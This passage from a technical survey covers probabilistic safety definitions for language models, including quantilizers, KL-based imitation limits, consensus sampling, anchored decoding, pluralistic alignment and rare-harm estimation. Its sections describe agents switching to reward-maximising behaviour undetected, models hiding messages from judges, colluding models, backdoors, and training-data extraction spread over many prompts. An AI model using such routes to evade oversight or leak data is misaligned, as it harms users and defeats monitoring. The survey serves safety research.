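The same kind of limit appeared earlier in work on AI agents. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, an agent that ranks actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top share q of a base distribution, such as the actions a human might take. Every action in the top share becomes 1/q times as likely as under the base distribution, and the rest are never chosen. For any measure of harm that is never negative, the expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. For example, a quantilizer that uses the top 10% causes at most ten times the expected harm. In terms of near access-freeness, q = 1/1,024 corresponds to 10 bits.

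Some familiar methods satisfy similar limits. Choosing the best of n responses makes no response more than n times as likely, because a response must be among the n draws to be chosen. With rewards between 0 and 1, the exact optimum of the RLHF objective makes no response more than e^{1/β} times as likely. For β = 0.1 this factor is about 22,000, so a one-in-a-billion event could happen as often as once in 45,000 responses.

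MIRI notes that quantilizers depend heavily on the choice of base distribution and do badly in repeated games. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 can make an action ten times as likely as it is under the base distribution. These factors multiply across decisions, so over ten decisions it can make a particular sequence of actions ten billion times as likely.

### When the reference is an imitation

Developers usually have only a model trained to imitate the distribution they trust. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that an agent can stay close to such a model and still do things that the people the model imitates would never do. Suppose people never take a certain action, the model takes it 1% of the time, and an agent copies the model exactly. The KL divergence is 0 from the agent to the model and 0.01 from the people to the model, but infinite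 from the agent to the people.

Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how people act and gives shorter programs more weight. The argument has four steps.

1. For any hypothesis about people, there is another that agrees with it until some event that has never happened before, and then switches to maximising the agent's reward.
2. The second program is longer by only Δ bits, which describe the event, the reward and a search for good actions. Its prior weight is therefore at least 2^−Δ times that of the first.
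3. Both hypotheses have made the same predictions so far, so no amount of past data favours one over the other.
4. When the event happens, the imitator still gives a share of about 2^−Δ to reward-maximising behaviour. An agent can adopt this behaviour at a total cost of about Δ bits, however long it then continues.

If Δ were 100 bits and the agent went on to produce a million tokens, the divergence would average 0.0001 bits per token. More training data hardly helps, because the complexity of the simplest event that has yet to happen grows with the data more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. A limit on max-divergence doesn't help either, since the share in step 4 bounds the ratio for every course of action. The problem is the reference, so a stricter measure of distance would not fix it.

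No real model is an ideal Bayesian imitator, so the researchers also ran an experiment with the base version of Mixtral, an open language model. An agent played a teacher in a conversation of up to 256 tokens and earned a reward when a student, played by Mixtral, replied with positive sentiment. A fixed budget limited the agent's total KL divergence from Mixtral over the whole conversation.

With 20 nats of divergence allowed, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which earned a reward of 0.5 because an empty reply counts as neutral. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns, after which silence was the natural continuation. With 10 nats, the agent stayed silent only some of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo, as judge, still preferred the original model's teaching to the 10-nat agent's in 85% of comparisons, and to the 20-nat agent's in 89%.

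A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps silent in this way, so the agent was probably further from human behaviour than from the model of human behaviour. The experiment supports the claim that a small budget can allow a lasting switch to some simple behaviour, but it doesn't show that reward-maximising behaviour is simple in general, which the theorem also assumes. A teacher's silence is also very different from the loss of human control that worries the researchers.

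The remedy Cohen and colleagues propose is a pessimistic imitator, which keeps a set of plausible hypotheses and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If one of the hypotheses is true, the imitator never overstates how likely people are to do something, so a KL limit relative to it is at least as strict as one relative to the people themselves. The minimum probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks a human for help. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of such an imitator. Total variation would be no substitute for KL divergence. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a total variation limit, only reward-maximising actions become more likely, even if the reference copies the trusted people perfectly.

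### How much reward a KL budget buys

KL limits are also meant to preserve a model's abilities while it learns to earn more reward. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, calculated the most reward that any method can gain within a given budget. Earlier work had bounded the gain by a multiple of the square root of the KL divergence, for rewards without heavy tails. The exact gain at the optimum is

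λ × [KL(π ‖ π_base) + KL(π_base ‖ π)],

where λ is the weight of the KL penalty (β in the RLHF objective) and π is the optimal model.

In the earlier example, a penalty weight of 0.5 reduced compliance with a harmful request from 10% to 1.5%, so the average reward rose from 0.90 to 0.985. The two divergences are 0.061 and 0.110, and half their sum is the gain of 0.085. The gain can also be written as a covariance under the base model, so a developer can estimate it from the base model's responses before training.

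On a safety task and a summarisation task, best-of-n sampling came close to the limit, while three common training algorithms, PPO, GRPO and DPO, remained well below it. Two models at the same KL distance can therefore differ a lot in reward.

The limit also assumes the reward is correct. If training uses an imperfect proxy, the gap between the gain from the true reward and the gain from the proxy can grow exponentially with the proxy's error and with 1/λ. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that averaging several reward models reduces the problem if their errors cancel out, but not if the models share errors.

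### Consensus sampling

A developer who doesn't trust any single model may still believe that most models in a group are safe. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) shows how to use this belief without knowing which models are safe. The method is meant for harms that no judge can detect, such as an image that secretly encodes a credit card number.

Suppose there are m models, of which at least s are safe. In each round, the algorithm picks a model at random, draws a response and calculates its probability under all m models. It then accepts the response with probability

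(average of the s lowest probabilities) / (average of all m probabilities).

If it accepts nothing in R rounds, it abstains. The table gives three invented responses, with three models of which two are assumed safe.

| Response | Model A | Model B | Model C | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 4 × 10^−9 | 6 × 10^−9 | 5 × 10^−9 | 0.90 |
| Hidden message from C | 10^−9 | 10^−9 | 0.5 | 6 × 10^−9 |
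| Harmless answer that only A is likely to write | 5 × 10^−9 | 10^−12 | 10^−12 | 0.0006 |

For any set of unsafe responses, the algorithm's risk is guaranteed to be at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. In each round, the chance of drawing a given response is the average of the probabilities that the m models assign to it. Multiplying this by the chance of acceptance gives the average of the s lowest probabilities, which can't exceed the average over the s safest models. The risk over R rounds is at most R times the risk of one round.

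The drawback is that the algorithm may abstain. Suppose two models in a group of three are safe and have an overlap of 0.2, which is the sum over all responses of the smaller of the two probabilities they give each response. The algorithm then abstains with probability at most 0.9^R after R rounds. Lowering this limit to 1% takes 44 rounds, which makes the risk bound 44 times the safe models' average risk.

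Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on 30 image prompts with Janus-Pro-7B, a model that generates images as tokens. Two of the three sources were ordinary samples from the model, and images from the third contained a hidden 20-digit number. Picking a source at random would give an image with a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned such an image, and its abstention rate was 37% with one round, 23% with two, 10% with three and 0% with four.

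This was an easy test because the two safe sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely, and the third put all its probability on its own image. In this case the theory predicts abstention rates of 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6.25%, which are consistent with the results, given the small sample of 30 prompts. Separately trained language models may overlap very little, and the overlap can shrink exponentially with the length of the response, so the method is more promising for short, constrained answers, such as "yes" or "no" or a chemical formula.

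It also needs the true probabilities under every model, which an untrusted provider could falsify. Kalai and colleagues expect it to work better against backdoors, which an attacker would have to plant in several models, than against jailbreaks, which often work on many models at once.

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) objects that frequent abstention makes the method less useful, and that colluding models can worsen this problem by giving safe responses very low probabilities. The paper's variant never abstains. After R failed rounds, it picks one of the rejected responses, favouring those that came closest to acceptance. This adds a second term to the risk, (1 − Z)^R × ρ, where Z is the chance of acceptance in one round and ρ is the chance that the fallback response is unsafe.

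The paper treats this term as negligible because it vanishes as R grows, but its main bound requires R to be no larger than the number of models. With three models and Z = 0.1, the fallback would supply 73% of the answers, and the original guarantee doesn't cover those answers.

### Anchored decoding

In *Anchored Decoding*, He, Hayase and colleagues (2026) apply near access-freeness to existing language models, measuring closeness mainly by KL divergence. They pair a strong "risky" model, which may have memorised copyrighted books, with a weaker safe model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. At each token, the method considers the distributions within a KL limit of the safe model's and uses the one closest to the risky model's. This distribution is a weighted geometric mean of the two models' distributions.

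For example, suppose there are two possible next words, and the one that continues a famous novel has probability 0.99 under the risky model and 0.01 under the safe one. A budget of 0.1 nats lowers that word's probability from 0.99 to about 0.08. The budgets for all tokens add up to a limit on the whole response. Tokens on which the models agree use little of the budget, so the method saves the rest for later tokens. It also starts with a smaller budget if the prompt looks memorised.

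The researchers tested six pairs of models on excerpts from 16 copyrighted novels, using six measures of copying. The method removed up to 75% of the difference in copying between the risky and the safe model, while keeping fluency and factual accuracy close to the risky model's. With Llama 3.1 70B as the risky model and a safe model of 1.8 billion parameters, generation took 1.1 times as long.

These measurements are better evidence than the formal guarantee. At 0.1 nats per token, a 200-token response has a total budget of 20 nats. A KL limit of 20 nats would allow an event that is one in a billion under the safe model to happen 97% of the time. He et al. also prove a version for max-divergence, but a 20-nat limit on max-divergence would still allow the event to happen almost half the time.

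### Many prompts together

Most of these limits apply to one prompt at a time. If a harm fits into a single response, n prompts make it at most n times as likely as one prompt does. This doesn't hold for a harm spread over several responses. Suppose a text has three parts, each with probability 1/1,000 under the safe model. With k = 10, the limit allows the model to produce each part with certainty. Three prompts could then yield the whole text, while three responses from the safe model would contain it with a probability of one in a billion.

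Aloni Cohen (2026) proves in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* that an entire training set can be recovered this way, however small k is. The safe model in the proof produces only random bits. To illustrate, suppose a model answers each numbered prompt with a coin flip biased slightly towards the corresponding bit of the training data. With k = 0.1, the right bit comes up 53.6% of the time, and a majority vote over about a thousand repetitions of the prompt finds it with 99% probability.

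The algorithm that takes the minimum of two models doesn't guarantee the same k for every prompt, so a single prompt can also defeat it. Suppose a prompt describes the ideas of a certain book without quoting it. The model trained on the book outputs its text with probability 1, while the other model would output the same text with probability 10^−30. The minimum is 10^−30 for this text and zero for everything else, so rescaling gives the text probability 1. For this prompt, k is about 100 bits.

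Aloni Cohen replies with a definition that covers the user's whole interaction with the model. It protects users who would be unlikely to copy a work if the model had never had access to it. Differential privacy adds randomness to training so that no single item has much effect on the resulting model. It satisfies the definition if no protected expression appears in more than one training item. Because this limit on each item's effect applies to the model itself, it holds for any number of prompts.

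The risk of copying, however, is at most about e^ε × N × β, where ε measures the strength of the privacy, N is the number of copyrighted works in the data and β is the user's risk without access. With ε = 5 and 200,000 works, this limit is about 30 million × β, so it is informative only if β is below about 1 in 30 million.

### Where the reference comes from

Training without certain data works best when the data are easy to identify. A novel has a definite text, although quotations and parodies make it hard to remove completely. Deception and manipulation appear throughout human writing, so it's unclear what a model trained without them would be like. Vyas and colleagues suggest that a small, carefully checked dataset could serve instead. The safe model in anchored decoding shows that this is feasible for copyright, but openly licensed text can still contain instructions for making a poison.

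The usual reference in RLHF is the model before tuning. It is always available, but developers tune it because they don't trust all its behaviour. Staying close to it is a reasonable way to preserve its abilities, but would be a circular definition of safety. A reference that complies with harmful requests 10% of the time is at distance zero from itself, so it would count as perfectly safe.

Alignment can also be treated as learning an ideal model's distribution from human preferences, assuming that people's choices between pairs of responses reveal its probabilities. Under suitable assumptions, the error shrinks in proportion to one over the number of comparisons. The weak point is the assumed link between preference and probability. For example, if we assume that people choose each response in proportion to its ideal probability, and careless raters pick bomb instructions over a refusal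 1% of the time, then the ideal model must give the instructions 1/99 of the refusal's probability.

Other work postulates an ideal distribution. *The Devil Behind Moltbook* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies groups of AI agents that train on their own outputs, including Moltbook, a social network for such agents. It defines safety by the divergence KL(π* ‖ P), where P is the system's distribution and π* is the distribution that human values would prescribe. The paper does not assume a formula for π* or a way to sample from it, so nobody can measure this divergence for a real system.

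The direction of the divergence causes further problems. If π* never gives a harmful response and the system gives one 20% of the time, but otherwise matches π*, the divergence is only 0.22 nats. If π* spreads its probability over ten polite refusals and the system always gives the same one, the divergence is infinite.

An ideal distribution π* can be useful in a proof even if it is only postulated. Wang and colleagues show that when a system trains only on its own outputs, the information it holds about π* cannot increase. They conclude that safety inevitably declines, but this result alone doesn't rule out the information staying the same. They also argue that rare safe responses can drop out of the training data. A response with probability one in 10,000 is missing from a sample of 1,000 about 90% of the time, and training then does nothing directly to preserve it.

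### Comparing two models from their outputs

If a reference model exists, a tester can compare it with another model using only samples from both. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) presents a test for whether changing the prompt or model alters the distribution of responses.

The tester draws the same number of responses from each model and converts each response into a vector that represents its meaning. The tester then calculates the similarity of every pair of responses from the reference, and of every pair with one response from each model. If the models behave alike, these two sets of similarities should look much the same. The difference between them is the effect size.

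To find out whether chance could explain the difference, the tester pools all the responses, repeatedly divides them at random into two equal groups, and recalculates the difference each time. If 4 of 999 random divisions give a difference at least as large as the original, the p-value is (1 + 4)/(1 + 999), or 0.005. The test requires no further calls to either model and no assumption about the shape of the distributions.

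A low p-value is good evidence that the models differ, but Rauba and colleagues stress that a high one doesn't show they are the same, because the test detects only differences that affect the similarity scores. It can also miss rare responses. If the only difference is that one model gives harmful responses 1% of the time, a sample of 100 may contain none, and one or two would hardly change the similarity scores.

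A tester who can also calculate probabilities can estimate the KL divergence by averaging the log-ratio over the model's own responses, and the largest log-ratio is a lower bound on the max-divergence. Access to probabilities can matter a great deal for detecting hidden messages. In its idealised form, the scheme that Kalai and colleagues used to hide messages in images leaves the distribution of images exactly unchanged for anyone without the secret key, so no test on the images alone could detect it.

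## Alignment as the right spread of answers

Suppose a model makes the doctor a man every time a user asks for a story about one. Each story is harmless by itself, so the judge passes every one and the harm probability is zero. The problem is visible only across many stories. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) uses nearly the same example to distinguish instance harms, which a single output can cause, from distributional harms, which arise only from many outputs taken together.

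An average score can't capture this problem. Suppose one model always writes male characters, another always writes female characters, and a third does each half the time, with stories that are otherwise alike. Whatever scores the judge gives, the mixed model's mean is halfway between the other two, so it can't beat both. Its harm probability is also halfway between theirs, and it can't beat both on CVaR either. A definition that favours an even split must therefore refer to the shares of male and female characters.

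### Stories that leave gender open

The example fits older models best. In *AI, Bias, and Inclusion* (2026), GPT-3.5 made 67.5% of its doctors male, although the prompts never mentioned gender. Later models tend to write more women than men. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025), Chen, Zhan and colleagues asked ten models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, for 75 stories about each of 106 occupations, and inferred the main character's gender from the name. At least 80% of the characters were women in 35 occupations and men in only five. GPT-2 XL, which predates intensive alignment training, wrote about men in 82% of its stories.

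The stereotypes remained despite this shift. In all ten models, the ranking of occupations from most to least male matched people's ratings of how male each job seems more closely than it matched US employment figures. A model can therefore include many women overall in its writing and still associate carpentry with men.

*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) followed the shift through training, using 9,600 narratives about people in 15 occupations from four successive versions of OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Compared with the pretrained version, the odds of a female character were 2.31 times as high after supervised fine-tuning, 2.77 times after preference training and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning. The confidence intervals for the three stages overlap, so the initial rise is much clearer than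 the later ones. An odds ratio of 3.14 raises a 50% share of women to 76%, but a 10% share to only 26%, which helps to explain how the stereotypes persist.

The cause is unclear. The fine-tuning data contained only 7.7% more female than male words, and its mentions of the chosen occupations were mostly male. A slight preference in a reward model could have a large effect. At the optimum of the RLHF objective, a reward advantage of 0.1 for stories about women multiplies their odds by 2.7 if the penalty weight is 0.1. But such a preference can't explain the rise after supervised fine-tuning, which uses no reward.

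Some differences are too small to notice in a single story. *Once Upon a Bias* (2026) compared 62,711 children's stories that models wrote for sons or daughters. Across 15 models, the ratio of words about agency to words about communion was 16.3% higher in the stories for sons. Judging by the raw counts, the difference is roughly half a word per story in each category.

None of these measurements determines what the right shares would be. Gadhia and colleagues use employment figures as a reference point but explicitly not as a target, because a model that matched them would reproduce whatever inequality they contain.

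### Matching a population

For questions of opinion, one possible target is the spread of answers that people actually give. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, call a model distributionally pluralistic with respect to a population if, for a given prompt, it is as likely to give each response as that population is:

P_model(y | x) = P_population(y | x).

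Suppose 50% of a city's residents want more car-free streets, 30% want them with exemptions and 20% want none. A distributionally pluralistic model would give these answers in the same proportions across the people who ask. The usual measures of distance between distributions still apply, with the population's answers as the reference instead of a trusted model's.

This differs from presenting several views in one response, which Sorensen and colleagues call Overton pluralism, after the political term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable. An Overton-pluralistic model would describe all three positions to everyone. Its responses could be identical every time and need not mention how common each position is.

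The two kinds of pluralism suit different uses. Researchers who want to pilot a survey on simulated respondents need each answer to appear in the right proportion. Someone who wants advice would be badly served by a single randomly chosen opinion, especially without any hint that the next person might hear the opposite. Sorensen and colleagues also note that this randomness is undesirable where a model's behaviour needs tight control.

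A developer must also choose which population the model should match, and the right choice isn't obvious for a general assistant such as ChatGPT. Matching a whole country can hide large errors about the groups within it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives an example of two equal-sized groups, in which 80% of one and 20% of the other choose option A. A model that swaps these figures when asked about each group still gets the overall share right, at 50%, but its total variation distance from each group's answers is 0.6.

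### A dangerous view held by 2%

If 2% of a population hold a dangerous view, a model that matches the population's views perfectly would express it in 2% of its answers, or about 20,000 in a million. The distance between the model's distribution of answers and the population's would be zero, but the model would fail any limit on harm probability below 2%.

If a developer deletes the view and rescales the other answers to sum to one, the total variation distance from the population is only 0.02. Deleting the views of a harmless religious minority of the same size would produce the same distance. Wu and Bodhwani describe a similar case, in which a group's answers split 70%, 20% and 10%, and a model predicts 70%, 30% and 0%. The distance is only 0.1, yet the model gives no probability to a view held by one person in ten. The KL divergence from the population to the model is infinite in all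 these cases, so it reveals the deletion but doesn't distinguish a dangerous view from a harmless one.

Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that matching a population's answer frequencies can mean voicing harmful opinions. They suggest restricting the model to a window of reasonable answers, which amounts to filtering the population's distribution. They count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. To find the window, a developer could survey people, group their answers, and then either poll people on which answers are reasonable or require a minimum level of support. The developer could also set its own limits, for example for safety.

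These procedures can give different results. A minimum support of 5% would exclude the dangerous view held by 2%, but it would also exclude the religious minority's view and admit a dangerous view held by 30%. Polling for reasonableness lets a majority decide which minority opinions count. Limits from above can separate dangerous views from merely unpopular ones, but then the developer, or whoever instructs the developer, decides which views are dangerous. The population's answers determine each view's share inside the window, but not where the window's edges should be. Wu and Bodhwani make a related distinction between estimating what people believe and deciding how a system should act on those beliefs.

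### How tuning changes variety

Alignment training often makes a model's responses more alike. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that much of the variety between responses moves into individual responses. They put 434 contested questions, such as whether the gender pay gap is a myth, to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 before and after chat tuning. They sampled five responses per question, and GPT-4 labelled each response "yes", "no", "both" or "other".

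The untuned model mostly answered yes or no, and its answers to the same question often differed. The tuned model mostly presented both sides, and did so consistently. Its responses were about eleven times as long, and the average word overlap between responses was 0.36, up from 0.17 for the untuned model. In a separate comparison on 50 open-ended questions, information that only the untuned model gave tended to be unhelpful.

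So tuning may lose less information than the drop in variety suggests. However, an answer that gives both views can make a 90–10 split look even, so the tuned model is a worse guide to how common each view is. The study relied on GPT-4 for its labels and helpfulness ratings, and its main comparison covers only one pair of small models.

Tuning can also make a model worse at predicting people. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, used 10,050 human decisions in multi-round games to compare 120 pairs of models before and after alignment training. The games involved bargaining, persuasion, negotiation, and repeated choices such as whether to cooperate. At each decision, they recorded the probabilities a model gave to the available moves, such as "accept" and "reject", and then correlated these with what the people did.

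The untuned model did better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. Untuned models still won about five times as often when both models received the same prompt format, so format doesn't explain the result. The result reversed for simpler decisions. Tuned models won by about 4 to 1 on games played only once and by 2 to 1 on choices between lotteries, and they also did better in the opening round of the longer games. Shapira and colleagues conclude that tuning shifts predictions towards what people approve of, and that this works until players start to bluff and retaliate.

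This is strong evidence about prediction but weaker evidence about matching shares. Correlation doesn't change if all of a model's probabilities are halved, so a model could track human decisions closely and still get the overall rate of acceptance badly wrong.

### Sampling a stated distribution

Asking a model for particular shares does not reliably produce them. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026), five models had to invent people for image prompts, 49.5% of them men. Over 1,000 draws, DeepSeek produced 51.9% men, but the other four models produced between 0% and 3.1%. The example in the instructions described a woman, which may have contributed to the shortfall.

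A developer can correct the proportions of a model's answers without retraining it, by drawing extra answers and discarding some. *Statistical attribute alignment for black-box generative AI via output post-processing* (2026) develops this approach. If 80% of a model's stories are about women and the rest are about men, the developer can keep every story about a man and a random quarter of those about women. The kept stories are then evenly split, and each takes 2.5 draws on average. If a model produces men in only 3.1% of its answers, raising that share to 49.5% takes about 16 draws per kept answer. Filtering can't help if the model never produces men. The method can also set a target for a whole sequence of outputs, such as exactly five men in every ten. Without such a target, independent draws with even odds produce all men in about one of every 1,024 batches of ten.

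Training changes the probabilities a model assigns to its outputs. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) found in *Sample What You Say* that Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct could usually state a requested distribution correctly but not sample from it. When the prompt described a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time, the model gave heads a probability of 67.8%.

The difficulty in training is that no single draw is right or wrong. Their starting point, the algorithm GRPO, samples a group of responses and reinforces those with above-average rewards. If the whole group receives one score for how well it matches the target, every response is exactly average and the model learns nothing. Arabi and colleagues therefore give each response i, with outcome x, its own reward:

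A_i = 2(q(x) − p̂_{−i}(x)).

Here q(x) is the target probability of the outcome, and p̂_{−i}(x) is its share among the other responses in the group. Suppose the target is a fair coin and five draws give four heads and one tail. For each head, three of the other four draws are heads, so its reward is 2(0.5 − 0.75), or −0.5. For the tail, none of the other four are tails, so its reward is 2(0.5 − 0), or +1, and training makes tails more likely.

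The table shows results on 100 targets from families of distributions that the model had not seen in training. The error is the median total variation distance from the target, minus the distance a perfect sampler would have with the same number of draws. MMLU tests general knowledge, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions.

| Method | Sampling error | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
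| No training | 0.589 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Best temperature for each target | 0.478 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Supervised training on the target probabilities | 0.406 | 48.2% | 28.1% |
| Reward for each outcome | 0.376 | 58.3% | 52.8% |

The new reward avoided the large losses of supervised training, but most of the error on unfamiliar distributions remained. Results were better on tasks that stated the distribution of answers to an opinion question or of colours in an urn. Training on such tasks removed 80% to 92% of the error on new prompts, but lowered the MMLU score by 2.1 points. The method needs a finite list of outcomes, so it doesn't yet apply to free text such as stories.

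In these tests, the prompt usually told the model what share of people gave each answer. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained Llama 3.2 1B to match human answers without including those shares in the prompt. Jo measured the match by Wasserstein distance, which is how far probability has to move along the scale of answers to turn one distribution into the other. On unseen questions from US opinion surveys, the trained model's average distance from the public's answers was 0.13, compared with 0.22 for the original model across the dataset. Training on one topic also improved the match on almost every other topic.

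The side effects were hard to predict. Training on opinion surveys lowered the model's MMLU scores on almost all the topics shown. Training on short answers from the quiz show *Family Feud* raised them, but the model then cut off about a third of its short stories and consistently told jokes without a punchline. Jo suggests the model had learned to stop early. These results come from one very small model, and larger ones may keep more of their abilities.

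### Harm that exists only in combination

Someone might also piece together dangerous knowledge from several responses that are each harmless on their own and useful to other people. A filter that checks one response at a time would pass them all, and the harm probability of every prompt could be zero.

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, propose a definition of safety based on what the person learns. Let p₀ be the person's belief in the correct answer to a dangerous question before using the model, and p₁ the belief afterwards. The leakage is

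p₁ log(p₁ / p₀).

If the belief rises from 0.25 to 0.9, the leakage is 1.15 with natural logarithms. A rise from 0.025 to 0.09 is the same in proportion but gives a leakage of only 0.12, because the person still doesn't know the answer. A system is safe under this definition if the expected leakage over k interactions is at most ε for any k prompts the person chooses and any prior belief from a given set.

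If each interaction leaks at most ε, then k interactions leak at most kε, plus a term for information that emerges only when responses are combined. That term is zero under certain independence assumptions. Keeping the total over 100 interactions to at most 1 would then require a limit of 0.01 for each.

A system can enforce such a limit, ε, by withholding responses at random. It returns the model's response with probability ε divided by the worst-case leakage of a single response, and otherwise returns nothing. If the worst case is 1.15 and the limit is 0.01, it answers less than 1% of the time. Legitimate users lose the same share of useful answers wherever the system applies this rule. Glukhov and colleagues also prove a more general bound, which shows that any mechanism that meets the limit restricts what ordinary users can learn, most severely when their questions are close to the dangerous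 one.

The definition is hard to apply because the developer would need to know which answers are dangerous and what potential attackers already believe. The limit also covers only k interactions, so a person with several accounts could exceed it unless the developer can link the accounts.

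## Measuring a small probability of harm from samples

Most of the definitions so far depend on probabilities that nobody can calculate exactly, so a tester has to estimate them from samples. This is easy when harm is common, but when harm is rare, the tester may learn very little from thousands of harmless responses, and the judge's mistakes can outnumber the harmful responses.

### Greedy tests and sampled tests

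Safety tests often use greedy decoding. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn, 2024) compares this practice with sampling, mainly for unlearning, which is training meant to make a model forget certain facts. One Llama 2 model had been trained to forget the Harry Potter books, and its greedy answers suggested that it had forgotten them. When the researchers sampled answers instead, the upper confidence bound on the chance of a correct answer was above 10% for 38% of the questions.

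The same pattern appeared with harmful requests. For each of three models (Phi-1.5, Vicuna 7B and Mistral 7B), the average toxicity of 1,024 sampled responses to one request was well above that of the greedy response. For two unlearning methods, the greedy score did match the average, but individual responses varied widely around it, so even a matching greedy score can mislead.

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measured how quickly "forgotten" facts return when someone keeps sampling. With a yes-or-no judge, their measure is the chance that at least one of k responses reveals the fact. If c of n sampled responses reveal it, an unbiased estimate is

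1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n. With 2 leaks in 200 responses, the estimate for k = 128 is 0.87. The table gives averages for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on questions about invented authors.

| Model | 1 response | 8 responses | 128 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the facts | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.886 |
| Unlearned with NPO, a common method | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.745 |
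| Retrained from scratch without the facts | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.622 |
| Unlearned with RULE, the researchers' method | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.041 |

The rise from 0.206 to 0.745 is weak evidence that unlearning failed, because the retrained model's score rises almost as steeply even though it was never trained on the facts. Its correct answers must be guesses, and guessing often works when the question is about a writer's field of study and there are 128 attempts. The gap between NPO and the retrained model, which is 0.04 for one response and 0.12 for 128, is better evidence of remaining knowledge. RULE, which repeatedly trains against leaks sampled from the current model, scores far below the retrained model, so it has probably taught the model to avoid the right answers rather than forget them.

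Leakage also depended on the sampling settings. With top-p at 0.2, it hardly increased with k, even at temperature 1. A test therefore has to use the settings that users will get.

Angell and colleagues made the largest comparison for harmful requests, using 313 of them. The table adds four models to the earlier figures for Llama 3.1 8B and shows the share of requests with at least one harmful response.

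| Model | Greedy response | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The greedy-decoding figures for the last four models correspond to five, five, three and one requests. These counts are too small to rank the models reliably, but repeated sampling separates them clearly.

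### What harmless samples rule out

Suppose x of n independent responses to a prompt are harmful. The Clopper–Pearson interval gives a range for the harm probability p without any assumption about the model. Its upper limit is the value of p at which the probability of x or fewer harmful responses is 2.5%, and its lower limit is the value at which the probability of x or more is 2.5%. The interval contains the true p in at least 95% of tests. The table shows the interval for 10,000 responses.

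| Harmful responses in 10,000 | 95% interval for p, per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.7 |
| 1 | 0.025 to 5.6 |
| 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 |
| 100 | 81 to 121 |

A single harmful response leaves p anywhere between about one in 400,000 and one in 1,800.

If no response is harmful, the lower limit is always zero, and a tester may prefer to put the whole 5% on the upper limit. That limit then solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so

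p = 1 − 0.05^{1/n} ≈ 3/n.

This is called the rule of three, where 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. The harm probability could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 after 10,000 harmless responses, and as high as 95% after only one.

Showing that p is below one in a million takes about three million harmless responses to one prompt, or 940 million for all 313 requests. A model whose p is one in ten million can still fail this test, because three million draws will include a harmful response 26% of the time. If one appears, the tester needs about 4.7 million draws in total, with no further harmful responses, to reach the same bound. Probabilities this small matter for a service like ChatGPT, which reportedly receives over 2.5 billion messages a day, as Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) note in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*.

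Each 95% bound can be wrong 5% of the time, so if a tester computes one for each of 313 prompts, about 16 could be wrong. To be 95% confident in all 313 bounds at once, the tester can replace the 3 in the rule of three with 8.7.

Sampling one response per prompt can be enough to bound the average probability of harm. If the prompts are random draws from the prompt distribution, 10,000 harmless responses to 10,000 different prompts bound that average at 3 in 10,000. A new prompt is at least as informative about the average as another response to an old one. The design fails only when the definition limits the harm probability of each prompt. Greedy decoding estimates both the average and the per-prompt probability poorly, however many prompts the test has.

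For graded scores, Scholten and colleagues use the same kind of bound as *Prompt Risk Control*, one that holds at every score level at once. With 1,024 responses and 95% confidence, the upper limit on the probability of scoring above any level is the observed share plus 3.8 percentage points. If no response scored above a certain level, Clopper–Pearson would give an upper limit of 0.29% instead of 3.8%, but that limit is valid only if the tester chose the level before the test.

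### Importance sampling

Most of the three million responses in a plain test are near-identical refusals. Importance sampling avoids this waste by drawing responses from another distribution, the proposal, that produces harmful ones more often. It then corrects for the change. If P is the model's distribution, Q is the proposal and h(y) is 1 for harmful responses and 0 for others, then

p = E_{y∼P}[h(y)] = E_{y∼Q}[h(y) P(y)/Q(y)].

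The weight of response y is P(y)/Q(y). The estimate is the average of the product of h(y) and this weight over k draws from Q, and it is unbiased as long as Q can produce every harmful response that P can.

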